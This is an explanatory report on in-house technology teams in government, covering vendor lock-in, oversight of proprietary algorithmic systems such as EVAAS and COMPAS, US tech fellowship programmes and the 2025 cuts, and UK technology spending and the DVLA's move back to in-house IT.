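# In-house technology teams in government: do they reduce reliance on vendors and improve control of digital and algorithmic systems?

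## What is in-house technology capacity, and how could it give government more control?

In-house technology capacity means a public body's own employees who can specify, build, test, run or change the systems it depends on. The usual alternative is outsourcing, which means paying an outside company to build or run a system or service. Governments outsource much of their software, and reformers have argued, mostly since the early 2010s, that governments should hire more technologists of their own. Some of these technologists work in digital service teams, which are government units that build services or help other agencies build and buy them. Many arrive through civic technology pipelines, meaning fellowships, internships and fixed-term posts. Reformers argue that this hiring will reduce governments' reliance on vendors and make officials better at buying, overseeing and answering for their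 systems. They often make these two claims together, but either could be true without the other.

Oversight matters most for automated decision systems. These are software systems that make, or substantially shape, official decisions about people, using either fixed rules or rules derived from past data (machine learning). For example, from 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical product licensed from the software company SAS. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the software compared the test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average, set the result against its margin of error, and put the teacher in one of five bands. From 2012, teachers could lose their jobs over a low score.

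SAS, not the district, calculated the scores. It treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to. It told its staff that correcting one teacher's score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' results. The judge let the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair go forward and dismissed their other claims. The district said it had dropped the contract by then.

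A few statisticians on staff would have partly helped the district. They could have audited the inputs, such as which pupils belonged to which teacher, and the court named data-entry mistakes among the ways a score might go wrong. But SAS refused to hand over its code, so they could not have checked that. To see the code, the district needed a different contract, and it probably needed someone technical involved when it signed the first one.

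Nevada gives schools extra money for "at-risk" pupils, identified by a score that a private company, Infinite Campus, computes by machine learning from about 70 facts about each child. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra money at $3,294 a pupil in the 2025 fiscal year. The list of factors is public but their weights are secret, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, and the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported that the company's founder regards the model's workings as proprietary. The number of at-risk pupils fell from 288,000 to about 63,000 in a year, mostly because the state chose to count only the lowest-scoring fifth, but which children fall in that fifth depends on the company's weights.

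Tanner and colleagues, working for the state's school funding commission, found that 60% of the at-risk pupils scored at the bottom level in English, against 26% of the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but the score already includes academic performance, so some overlap is expected. They conclude that the score targets need more precisely than a whole-group measure, "assuming" that the algorithm is accurate.

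### From buying to building

An agency that needs software can buy a finished product, largely the same one the vendor sells to everybody, and adjust only the settings the vendor lets it change. It can pay a company to write software to the agency's specification, in which case the contract determines whether the agency owns the code. It can mix inside and outside work, either by putting employees and contractors on one team or by getting some components from each source. Or it can build the software with its own staff. The UK Government's *Delivery Model Assessments* (2021), guidance for departments making this decision, adds joint ventures and government-owned companies. Insourcing means bringing outsourced work back to the agency's own staff.

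Governments usually buy AI rather than build it. Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024), in *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, cited a US senator's statement that more than half of federal agencies' AI tools came from commercial vendors, and expected the share to be higher in states and cities. Much of the case for reform is therefore about the informed buyer, a public body that still buys from vendors but has staff who can judge and direct what it buys.

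### Why buyers lose control

No contract can cover every situation a service will meet. When a benefits rule changes, or somebody finds a cheaper way to do the job, and no clause applies, it matters who has the right to decide. Economists call this right residual control. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models public services around it, with prisons as the main example.

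In the model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The service is worth B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i) to society and costs C = C₀ − c(e) to run, so cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The contract covers neither change. A contractor who controls the facility can cut costs without approval and keep all the savings, but must bargain with the government to be paid for better quality, and gets only half the gain. The contractor therefore keeps cutting until one more unit of effort saves only one unit of cost, c′(e) = 1. The best level of cost-cutting for society is lower, where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, because society also bears the lost quality. A public employee needs approval for any change and can expect at most half the gain from it, so the employee won't cut costs too far but won't improve quality much either.

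Private provision is therefore cheaper, and its quality can be higher or lower. The case for in-house work is stronger when cost-cutting does more damage to things nobody could write into the contract, while competition among contractors usually strengthens the case for contracting out. The argument fits software closely enough if the "facility" is the code, the data and the right to change them, although Hart and his co-authors were not writing about software.

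The model assumes that the government can see how far quality has slipped, even if it could never prove it to a judge. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019), a law review article on machine learning in US agencies, argued that agencies mostly cannot see this, because vendors keep designs secret, officials often lack the skill to understand the designs they are allowed to see, and some models are too complex for even their makers to understand. Hiring engineers addresses the lack of skill. It does much less about secrecy, though an engineer may know what to demand before the agency signs a contract, and it does not help with models that nobody understands.

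Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs so much, or needs so much knowledge that only the supplier holds, that the buyer stays. Mark Lerner, who had worked at the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, described a case in the Belfer Center's *Should this role be in-house, or outsourced?* (2021). Four technical leads, all contractors, held all the technical knowledge of a large Department of Homeland Security system. He estimated that losing them would have set the project back by months if not years. He had also seen officials on many projects repeatedly extend contracts because they could not risk a gap of more than a few days. This is one practitioner's account, in a piece that argues for hiring. Lerner notes that, by contrast, an agency that loses its call-centre contractor can find another fairly quickly.

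### Where staff could take some of it back

An agency's own technologists could act at four points: specifying a system, choosing the supplier, checking the work, and changing or ending the arrangement.

Wisconsin is an example of a government not specifying how a tool should work. Its courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely an offender is to reoffend. When a defendant named Loomis challenged its use and asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government's lawyers conceded that it was unclear how the tool accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger looked for evidence that the state had deliberated over this question and found none.

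COMPAS also shows why agencies need technical expertise when choosing a product. Researchers who reviewed it for California's prison department noticed that its formulas came from a sample of New York probationers, while the department would be scoring inmates and parolees, and they recommended against using it. Wisconsin had a report stressing the need to validate the tool on its own population, but used it on Loomis without doing so. California's reviewers were academics, so the experts need not be government employees, though someone inside government has to commission their work and act on the findings. An agency may also never formally choose between products. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* raised the problem of AI proposals that bypass the usual solicitation, and asked who in a local government has the capacity and leverage to manage their risks.

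Houston skipped the checking step entirely. Checking covers testing a system before launch and finding out whether it still works a year later on people who differ from those in the original data.

Changing a system can take very little skill. Amazon's face-matching product, Rekognition, came with a default confidence threshold of 80%, although Amazon's manual recommended 99% for many police uses. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used the default, and the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. Any police department with someone who can follow the manual can change that setting. To rewrite the model, however, an agency needs the code, the data, the legal right to alter them and people who understand them. Ending a contract also takes preparation, and the UK guidance tells departments to plan for an exit, including one forced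 on them when a supplier fails.

### Design choices as policy

Mulligan and Bamberger argue more broadly that agencies should care about thresholds and training samples because choices about a machine-learning system's design are also policy choices. Designers decide what the system should optimise, which measurable outcome will stand in for the one of interest, what kind of model to use, which data to train it on, and how officials will use the output. For example, a tool that predicts reoffending has to use re-arrest as its measure because nobody records every crime, but police arrest some groups more than others for the same conduct. Choosing re-arrest therefore helps determine who is counted as dangerous. The threshold does too, because it sets how many false alarms the agency will accept to avoid a miss.

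In US law, officials who make policy normally have to give reasons and invite public comment, but contracts are exempt from the comment requirement. An agency that buys a system therefore acquires the policy choices built into it without going through that process, and the vendor makes those choices using only its own expertise. Mulligan and Bamberger propose treating these design choices as policymaking and supplying the missing expertise from a central pool, modeled on the US Digital Service and 18F, a similar unit in the General Services Administration.

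One of their own examples shows a limit of in-house capacity. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several shops serving East African Muslims from the food stamp programme after a fraud-detection system flagged their sales. The system treated even-dollar amounts and large purchases minutes apart as suspicious, but the customers shopped in groups, ordered halal meat by the dollar and sometimes bought a whole goat. Using one model of fraud for every community was a policy choice that government programmers could have made as easily as a vendor's. In-house experts make scrutiny possible, but someone with authority still has to require it. The Taxpayer Advocate, an office within the US tax authority, pressed the agency to vet the rules in its automated systems as strictly as its written ones, and the agency did not agree.

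### What outsourcing has going for it

A supplier that serves many customers can spread its costs and share a specialist across several contracts when one department doesn't have enough work to fill that person's week. The UK guidance notes that this saving is lost when insourcing transfers the specialist to a single service. It also warns that public pay makes specialists hard to attract and keep, and that a department may struggle to keep up with fast-moving technology using its own recruits. Companies can pay market rates and may have already solved the same problem several times. Where several companies compete, a dissatisfied buyer can switch. The guidance counts IT and digital services among the well-established markets, where outsourcing carries less risk.

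It is less clear whether in-house teams are faster. A vendor with a finished product can deliver sooner than a team starting from nothing, but Mulligan and Bamberger call federal procurement notoriously slow, and in-house staff can respond to a change without renegotiating a contract. Choosing between building in-house and outsourcing also takes skill. The UK guidance expects a mid-range assessment to take three to six months and involve technical experts, so a department with no technical capacity is poorly equipped even to decide whether to outsource.

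### What counts as relying on a vendor

A government's reliance on vendors can mean three things. It can mean the share of its technology spending that goes to outside suppliers, which figures such as the UK's spending data measure. It can also mean that the government could not switch suppliers at an acceptable cost, or that it could not run and change a system if the supplier disappeared.

An agency's spending on vendors, its ability to leave them and its control over its systems can vary separately. Houston left SAS, but it was never able to run or correct EVAAS itself. An agency that buys ordinary laptops and email may spend nearly all its money on vendors and still be able to switch next year. In Lerner's case, the dependence was on what four people knew, which no budget line would show. A hiring programme could cut spending on contractors and leave the agency just as dependent on its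 main supplier. It could also make every contract easier to leave without reducing spending, or even while increasing it.

### Agencies do not choose at random

Comparing the number of failures in systems that governments built with the number in those they bought would unfairly favour vendors. The UK guidance suggests that generic services with competitive markets are easy to outsource, whereas bidders struggle with work that is badly defined or subject to frequent policy changes, or charge more to cover the risk. Difficult work is therefore more likely to stay in-house, and it goes wrong more often whoever does it.

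A comparison of in-house and purchased systems could also make in-house teams look more effective than they are. Building takes staff and money, and an agency that has both probably manages its purchases better too. Mulligan and Bamberger note that buying off the shelf often reflects an agency's realistic view of its own limits. Comparing a service before and after insourcing can mislead too. UK guidance tells departments to reconsider an arrangement when quality deteriorates, so work may come back in-house when quality is at its lowest, and some of the recovery might have happened anyway. A convincing study would compare services of similar difficulty, in agencies with similar resources, where something other than the agency's own judgement decided who did the work.

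## Where do government technologists come from, and do they stay?

To specify a system or check a vendor's work, a government has to recruit and keep technologists. Most technical staff come in through ordinary civil service hiring, which takes about 100 days in the United States, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Reformers have put much of their effort into special programmes that hire faster and select for technical skill. Nearly all of these offer fixed-term posts.

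### Short tours

The non-profit Code for America set the pattern in 2011, when it began sending small teams of developers and designers to city governments for about a year. Coding it Forward, which students founded in 2017, places students in summer technology internships in government. TechCongress puts technologists in congressional offices for about a year, where they work on bills and hearings rather than building or buying systems for an agency. In all three programmes, an outside organisation finds the people and the government tries them out at little risk. There is little independent evidence on how many of them later took government jobs.

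The federal government opened three routes in for technologists between 2012 and 2014. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme brings in experienced technologists, usually for a year at first. The US Digital Service grew out of the rescue of HealthCare.gov, the insurance website that broke down at its launch in 2013. It hired engineers for tours of up to four years and, according to Scripps News, worked with dozens of agencies. 18F, in the General Services Administration (GSA), worked more like a consultancy. Agencies paid for its time, so it had to show them it was worth the money, as Lawfare explained. Its staff also served limited terms. *Mobilizing Tech Talent* (2018), which the Partnership for Public Service wrote with the Digital Service's first two heads of recruitment, reports that the three had hired more than 600 people by 2018.

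The US Digital Corps, which GSA launched in 2021, hires people at the start of their careers for two years. GSA employs the fellows and lends them to other agencies, after asking both fellows and agencies whom they would like to work with. The program chose its first 40 fellows from more than 1,000 applicants in 2022, and 70 from more than 2,000 in 2024 (GSA, 2024).

In October 2023 an executive order told federal agencies to recruit people who could build, test and manage AI systems. The resulting hiring surge had no programme of its own, so agencies used existing fellowships and quicker hiring rules. More than 40 of the Digital Corps' 2024 fellows, for instance, went to AI projects. According to the Institute for Law & AI, agencies hired around 250 people in the surge's first year. Officials planned to hire 500 more by September 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption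 across the federal government* (2026), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Other countries rely less on short stays. In Germany, a fellowship that placed technologists in federal ministries for about three months grew into DigitalService, a federally owned company that now has more than 250 staff. The UK mostly hires its technologists as permanent employees. Its public sector has around 80,000 permanent digital and data staff and around 20,000 contractors.

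### Tech Force

The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025, is much larger than the fellowships before it. OPM, the federal government's human resources agency, set out to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists in the first cohort. It advertises the jobs, tests the applicants and circulates lists of those who pass. Agencies then hire from the lists and pay the recruits from their own budgets. Agencies can hire under Schedule A, a legal authority that lets them skip the usual scoring and ranking of candidates. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), a bulletin to its personnel offices, describes the posts as two-year appointments.

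OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had hoped to have the whole cohort as early as the end of March 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that in May agencies had made 180 to 200 hires, but only ten people had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that Kupor put it at "just about 500" on 17 November, and that an OPM spokesperson said the programme will reach its goal.

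OPM had plenty of candidates. In April it had lists of 353 software engineers, 201 data scientists and 163 others that agencies could pick from, according to FedScoop. In June, Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agency heads that they could hire from 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including graduates of a cybersecurity scholarship scheme. But Dawn Zimmer, chief information officer at the Department of Energy, said that onboarding took a long time even when Tech Force had found the people. Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and was put on administrative leave for a while because of the post.

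The older Presidential Management Fellows scheme had the same weakness. It also vetted candidates centrally and left the hiring to agencies, and over its last ten years about half of its finalists never got a federal job. The Institute for Law & AI blames this partly on the $8,000 fee that agencies paid OPM for each finalist they hired, and partly on waits so long that people probably took other work.

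Tech Force differs from the Digital Corps mainly in what it pays and in what it expects to happen afterwards:

| | US Digital Corps | US Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Largest intake | 70 (2024) | about 500 by November 2026, goal 1,000 |
| Entry grade on the federal scale | GS-9 | GS-14 |
| Starting pay | $86,000 in Washington | $150,000–200,000 |
| After two years | a permanent post is the aim | staying is not necessarily expected |

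GS-14 is close to the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that candidates lacked the experience usual at that grade, and that it was unclear how this would affect colleagues' morale. Most fellows are to work in teams made up only of Tech Force people. This may get projects finished quickly, but it gives permanent staff less chance to learn from the fellows.

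About 40 private companies train the fellows and can lend managers, who take leave from their employer but may keep deferred pay such as unvested shares. The partners OPM named at the launch include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Palantir, all of which sell to the government. So vendors are helping to train, and sometimes to manage, people who may later have to judge their products. Ethics experts were uneasy about the deferred pay, though few managers had arrived by May, and Kupor counted three or four on their way in.

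### Who stays

The only precise retention figures come from the Digital Corps itself. In June 2024 GSA reported that 97% of the first cohort had stayed for the full two years and that 95% of the graduates planned to continue in career civil service posts. In a starting class of 40, that means about one fellow dropped out and two graduates did not plan to continue. In August 2026 the programme's director, Kuang (2026), reported in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87% of 71 graduates, or about 62 people, were going on to full-time roles across government.

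Keeping 87% while the government was shedding staff is a good result, if the figure is accurate. But both numbers date from graduation day, so neither shows how many graduates were still in government a year later, and the earlier one measured only intentions. Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026), an outside account of the same ceremony, reported only that some graduates were staying and others were going to the private sector. The Corps also accepts about one applicant in 28, and people who compete that hard for an $86,000 government job probably already wanted a government career.

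Nextgov/FCW reported in May 2026 that the Corps had taken in no new class since January 2025. The fellows who graduated that summer were mostly, perhaps entirely, the class of 2024. Unless GSA has recruited since then, the programme with the best record of turning fellows into civil servants has no fellows left.

Retention at the Digital Service and 18F is harder to interpret because departures after four years were planned. Staff had to leave or find another federal job when their terms ran out.

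Evidence about the effect on host agencies is mostly anecdotal, and again it comes from the programmes. Kuang described two fellows, in their first government jobs or close to it, who worked on oversight of the US organ transplant system and led the first transfer of critical patient-safety data from contractor-managed systems to the government's own. GSA's administrator said that most of the FedRAMP team had some connection with the Corps, which suggests that a small programme can matter a great deal to one office and that the office depends on it.

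### What practitioners think went wrong

In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published *Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* (Vinton, Savaiano and Sigelmann, 2026), a review based on discussions with more than 100 people from the field. It reported that these people had no shared career path, no common methods and no agreed idea of what good work looked like.

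Civil service rules made it hard to recruit technologists, so each team got round them with fixed-term posts, special pay exceptions and one-off programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* argues that these exceptions gave Congress and agency leaders an excuse not to fix the rules, and it proposes making technologists as easy to hire as lawyers. Government lawyers have ordinary careers, with ranks and promotions, and agencies don't set up temporary programmes to hire them.

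The second complaint is that building a team became a goal in itself. A digital service team made an agency look modern, whatever the team was for, and teams tended to hire the same mix of skills for every problem. Most depended on a political leader's support, and few had formal authority. They also had no outside standard to be measured against, so they were "effectively grading their own homework". The lack of an outside standard helps explain why the retention figures come from press releases.

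Most participants in the review had worked in or around these teams, and Vinton and colleagues do not count how many people held each view. The review is good evidence of what insiders regret but weak evidence about whether a different hiring system would have worked better. Still, participants mostly criticised their own record when they had every reason to defend it, which makes their criticism more credible.

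### Pay, and other reasons people don't come

The UK has the best numbers on recruitment. According to the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025), half of digital and data recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, compared with 22% in 2019. The government mainly blames pay. Private employers paid more in every role that it compared, but the gap varied enormously:

| Role | Civil service pay compared with private sector |
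|---|---|
| Business analyst | −37% (£24,000) |
| Technical architect | −36% (£30,000) |
| Cyber specialist | −35% (£23,000) |
| Product manager | −35% (£25,000) |
| Development operations | −35% (£25,000) |
| Test engineer | −27% (£15,000) |
| Software developer | −10% (£5,000) |
| Infrastructure engineer | −9% (£5,000) |

A department can nearly match market pay for software developers, but it falls far behind for the people who work out what a system should do, how its parts fit together and whether it is secure. It needs those people to be an informed buyer even if it never writes code, so the pay gap may harm oversight more than software development.

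Pay is probably only part of the explanation. The comparison covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the gap widened while the failure rate more than doubled. Digital and data staff also grew from 3% of the central government workforce in 2021 to around 6%, so departments were trying to fill many more posts from the same labour market. The Digital Corps turned away more than 95% of its applicants at a salary well below what Tech Force now pays. Low pay seems to put off experienced people more than beginners.

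Technologists who join the British government tend to stay. Attrition averages 6% to 15%, and some of those who leave move to another public body. The government is not reassured, because it suspects that managers rarely remove weak performers, and that strong performers see little reward for staying and go to the private sector. Limits on headcount make things worse, because a department can often bring in a contractor more easily than it can create a permanent post. A contractor costs about three times as much a year as an employee, and takes their knowledge with them when the contract ends.

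Brookings counted more than 56,000 technical job listings posted by US federal agencies since 2016, of which a little over 1,600, just under 3%, mention AI. Listings that mention AI rose from none in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, about 8% of that year's technical listings. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, when Brookings published the count, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. That is about half the 2024 figure over a longer period, although the two counts may not use the same definition.

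The count of job listings is better evidence of what agencies ask for than of what their staff can do, since one listing can lead to several hires or none, and an engineer can learn to evaluate a model without having "AI" in the job title. Brookings itself found recent listings meant to speed up AI adoption that mentioned neither AI nor technology, and it worries that the right people will never find them.

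### What the 2025 cuts removed

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump turned the US Digital Service into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk. In February the administration fired about 40 of the service's existing staff, and 21 others resigned together in protest. On 1 March GSA closed 18F.

Several agency projects stopped when GSA closed 18F. On a website they set up afterwards, 18F's former staff say they had built new infrastructure for the National Weather Service and launched a pilot version of a new public website, which they were still expanding. By their account, the closure left the Weather Service with older technology that is less reliable and slower to use. The former staff are not neutral about their own dismissal, but the Weather Service did depend on people it did not employ,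 as Homeland Security did with Lerner's four contractors, even though 18F was a public supplier.

The losses went far beyond these two units. Nearly 20,000 technology employees left the federal government in 2025, according to OPM figures that Nextgov/FCW cited. Few of them can have been on fellowships, which never had nearly that many people, and the government did not fire most of them. Across all occupations, Fortune (2026) reported 386,826 departures between January 2025 and January 2026, of which about 17,000 were formal layoffs. Most of the rest were resignations and retirements. Many of these people had accepted an offer of paid leave in return for quitting, and some would have left in any year. About 122,000 people joined, 55% fewer than in 2024.

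New staff, including those the hiring surge had quickly brought in, were the easiest to dismiss because federal employees have weaker protection while on probation, which can last up to three years. Brookings notes that many of the government's AI specialists had been in their jobs for less than a year when the cuts began, and that nobody knows how many were dismissed because they were easier to remove.

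### Hiring again

By late 2026 agencies were describing the effects of the cuts and trying to recruit. At a conference in October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop, a person who reviews what an AI system does, was "untenable". "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, including contract support. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that Rojas would let AI agents work unattended only with minimal access, continuous monitoring and a serious analysis of the risks. Rojas also expected vendors to do more of the work by building AI into the products the department buys.

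Rojas was one official giving his opinion, and others disagreed. At the same event, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop. But Rojas concluded that the department, having lost staff, should check less and rely more on its suppliers, which is what reformers would have predicted.

FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026) reported in November that the Treasury had lost 33,000 employees since January 2025, including nearly 2,200 in IT management. Colleen Heller-Stein, who runs the unit that provides IT to the whole department, said she was actively recruiting IT professionals and that the Treasury had "leaned in very heavily" on Tech Force. Even if the Treasury had taken every Tech Force fellow hired so far, it would have replaced less than a quarter of the IT management staff it lost, and the replacements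 would have been at the start of their careers.

OPM, which helped carry out the cuts, is now pushing agencies to hire. In July it told them to write recruitment plans for AI, cybersecurity, software and other technology jobs, and to aim for at least a third of outside hires to be early in their careers, MeriTalk reported. Some departments had already refilled jobs they had paid people to leave. According to Federal News Network's *Thousands of feds who took the DRP have essentially been replaced* (2026), the Partnership for Public Service regards that turnover as a loss of institutional knowledge. A replacement may be just as good an engineer but will not know why older systems were set up as they were.

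### Do fixed-term posts leave anything behind?

The evidence is mixed on whether capacity built on fixed-term posts disappears as soon as a new administration stops wanting it. The closures of 18F and the old Digital Service are consistent with that. But thousands of permanent technologists left too, and most Digital Corps fellows, who were also on two-year terms, found further government jobs.

Two other features seem to matter more, the first being where the people end up. Digital Corps fellows worked inside host agencies that could hire them afterwards, and many did. 18F's staff belonged to a central unit, so a single decision at GSA ended their work everywhere. Fixed terms make a team even more vulnerable, because one that replaces its members every few years always has many recent arrivals, who are the easiest to dismiss and know the least about the agency.

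Legal footing may also help explain which programmes survived. Congress wrote the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme into law in 2017, and GSA announced a new class in 2026. 18F and the Digital Service had no such protection. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the Digital Corps survived without a statute, and a law can preserve a programme's name while its budget and purpose change.

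The Federation of American Scientists instead proposes organising permanent teams around services that the government has to provide anyway, such as renewing passports, and funding those services every year. Such a team should be harder to abolish because people still need the service. Its main American example is Direct File, the Internal Revenue Service's free online tax-filing service, which had one accountable owner and its own customer support. The agency still dropped Direct File after the 2025 filing season. Taxpayers still had to file returns, but they could use commercial software, and a service that competes with vendors may be easier to cancel than one that nobody else offers.

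Tech Force repeats the two-year design at a larger scale, with less expectation that fellows will stay. Two proposals would make staying easier. The Institute for Law & AI suggests an executive order that would let fellows who complete the programme take ordinary civil service jobs without competing against the general public, as returning Peace Corps volunteers can. In November 2026 a member of the House introduced a bill to give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent posts (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The first Tech Force fellows started work around April 2026, so their terms begin to run out in spring 2028.

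## Does hiring more technologists reduce dependence on outside suppliers?

If hiring technologists makes a government less dependent on suppliers, the effect ought to be visible in the UK, where central government has doubled its share of digital and data staff since 2021. But in its 2025 review the UK government found that public bodies still buy most of their technology work. It estimated that the whole public sector, including the NHS, councils and the police, spent about £26 billion on technology in 2023:

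| Where the money went | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | under 20% | £5bn |
| Contractors | 12% | £3bn |
| Managed services | 25% | £6.5bn |
| Consultants | 19% | £5bn |
| Everything else | about 25% | £6.5bn |

Contractors are temporary workers who fill jobs inside an organisation. Managed service companies run a whole system or process, such as IT support, and consultants are supposed to give advice for a limited time. Together these three groups received £14.5 billion, or 55% of the total. "Everything else" is the remainder, presumably mostly hardware, software licences and cloud services. Outside companies received about £21 billion, or four-fifths of the total.

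The government's estimate that a contractor costs three times as much as a permanent employee comes from the same data. Of these two groups combined, contractors were 18% of the people and about 40% of the cost. The average contractor cost £182,000 a year, compared with £61,000 for a permanent employee.

A department that swapped a contractor for an employee would probably save less than that, because departments often use contractors for scarce skills, while the average for permanent staff includes many people in lower-paid jobs. A department can also let a contractor go when a project ends. But technical architects, the best-paid role in the government's pay comparison, earn about £83,000 in the private sector. A department could match that, add a generous pension and still pay far less than £182,000.

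Contractors are the suppliers that new employees can most directly replace, but they account for a small part of technology spending. Replacing every contractor in 2023 with an employee at average cost would have saved the public sector about £2 billion, but it would have reduced outside companies' share of technology spending only from about 80% to about 75%.

### Why the bill stayed high

Part of the puzzle is that the hiring and dependence figures cover different parts of the public sector. Central government doubled its digital share, but it spends only £11 billion of the £26 billion. The NHS spends £8 billion and councils £5 billion, and digital staff make up only 2% of the council workforce. The UK government said that nobody consistently tracks the data it gathered for the review, so there is no matching figure for 2021. Dependence is high now, but it could have risen or fallen during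 the hiring.

It is also hard to say how much demand grew. The government reported that technology spending rose more slowly than headcount over five years, by 11% against 31%, but its footnote appears to describe the 11% as a compound annual rate. At that rate, spending would have grown by about half between 2019 and 2023, and suppliers' income could easily have grown alongside staff numbers.

Many officials blame headcount limits for departments' reliance on suppliers, and budget rules also encourage it. Departments get separate money for investment and for running costs. Permanent salaries mostly come out of running costs, while supplier fees are easier to count as investment, and investment money is easier to get. In the 2020 and 2021 spending reviews, less than half of new technology funding was for running costs, compared with a benchmark of 78%.

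This explanation is convincing for contractors but less so for the whole bill, because the digital workforce doubled despite limits on headcount. The government capped civil service numbers in 2023, in the middle of that growth, and removed the cap in 2024. Departments had also been buying managed services for decades before the cap.

Departments may also have hired the wrong mix of people. The civil service employs about two technical staff, such as software developers, for every digital employee in a non-technical job, such as project manager. In high-performing private companies the ratio is four to one. A 2022 government plan set a target for 6% of civil servants to work in digital and data jobs, counting project managers and developers equally. Project managers may help a department keep its suppliers to a timetable, but they can't take over a supplier's system.

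Organisations used to buy their own computers and hire a company to write software for them. Now they more often write software themselves and rent the computers, databases and standard tools. Everyone who answered the relevant survey question for the review used one of two cloud companies. A department that builds its own service on rented infrastructure replaces its dependence on an outsourcing firm with dependence on a cloud provider. This is usually a better position, because the department owns its code and employs the people who understand it, but its spending on outside suppliers may not fall.

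Large buyers could bargain jointly with technology suppliers, but mostly they don't. When Broadcom bought the software company VMware and VMware's prices rose, the government was exposed to the increase because it had no agreement covering all its departments. Twelve departments bought Google products through seven different resellers and missed volume discounts of 10%. Hiring excellent engineers does not by itself fix this, because joint bargaining takes buyers who know the market and some authority over what other departments sign.

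The hiring had not produced many informed buyers by 2024 either. Only 28% of the leaders surveyed thought their organisation had enough staff to monitor and manage its suppliers' performance. Public bodies' spending with managed service companies in 2023 exceeded the contract value by more than 50%. The government attributed some of the excess to departments changing their requirements, so supplier overcharging does not explain all of it. But a department that keeps changing its requirements partway through a contract is specifying them poorly, and in-house technologists should be able to help with that.

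### Ending the giant contracts

British reformers had tried another way to reduce dependence before most of this hiring. In the 2000s and early 2010s, departments had signed "full spectrum" contracts, which typically ran for ten years or more and covered everything from computers to customer service. *Government outsourcing*, the Institute for Government think tank's 2020 review of services that public bodies had taken back, reports that companies bid low to win these contracts and then charged heavily for each later change. Industry executives said those charges were often what made a contract profitable. This is the bargaining problem in the model by Hart and his co-authors.

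In March 2011 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, published a strategy to replace large technology contracts with smaller, shorter ones. In January 2014 it added "red lines", which ruled out extending existing contracts without a compelling case. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes these policies in its memorandum *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016).

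The early results were poor. Large companies received 94% of government spending with digital and technology suppliers in 2015-16, less than one percentage point below their share in 2012-13, according to National Audit Office figures quoted by the blog Campaign4Change. The 94% is the closest thing to an earlier figure for outside spending, but it covers only how the money was divided among suppliers, so it can't be compared with the 55%.

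Splitting up a large contract can't by itself reduce a government's total spending on suppliers, since small companies are suppliers too. It can make each supplier easier to replace, but it also creates work for the government. In a large contract, the main supplier manages the subcontractors and makes all the parts fit together. Once that supplier has gone, someone in government has to do that job, so departments that ended their large contracts needed more technologists just to keep buying from suppliers.

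### The licensing agency

The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which keeps the records of British drivers and vehicles, went further and brought its IT back in-house after more than two decades of outsourcing. Its last big contract, with IBM, Fujitsu and Concentrix, cost £1.6 billion over 13 years, according to Computer Weekly's *DVLA brings IT back in-house after decades of outsourcing*. That is about £123 million a year.

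Iain Patterson, the agency's chief technology officer, began investigating the contract in 2013. In the Government Digital Service's *It's all about people* (2015), he said that all IT work had to go through the contract and that the suppliers treated every new item as a contract change. Each change made the contract more complex and harder to leave, so the agency was paying for improvements that also increased its dependence on the suppliers.

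The agency left the contract in September 2015. More than 300 of the suppliers' staff moved to DVLA, bringing their knowledge of the old systems and making up about half of its new IT workforce of more than 630. DVLA still had suppliers, and before the big contract ended it completed or replaced more than 180 contracts with other companies.

DVLA had forecast that leaving would save about £70 million on the cost of tendering again and £22.5 million a year after that (DVLA's *Taking control of our future*, 2015). The figure in its annual report for 2015-16 looked much better. The whole agency's net operating cost was £78 million lower than in 2013-14, a fall of 19% from £405 million (DVLA, 2016).

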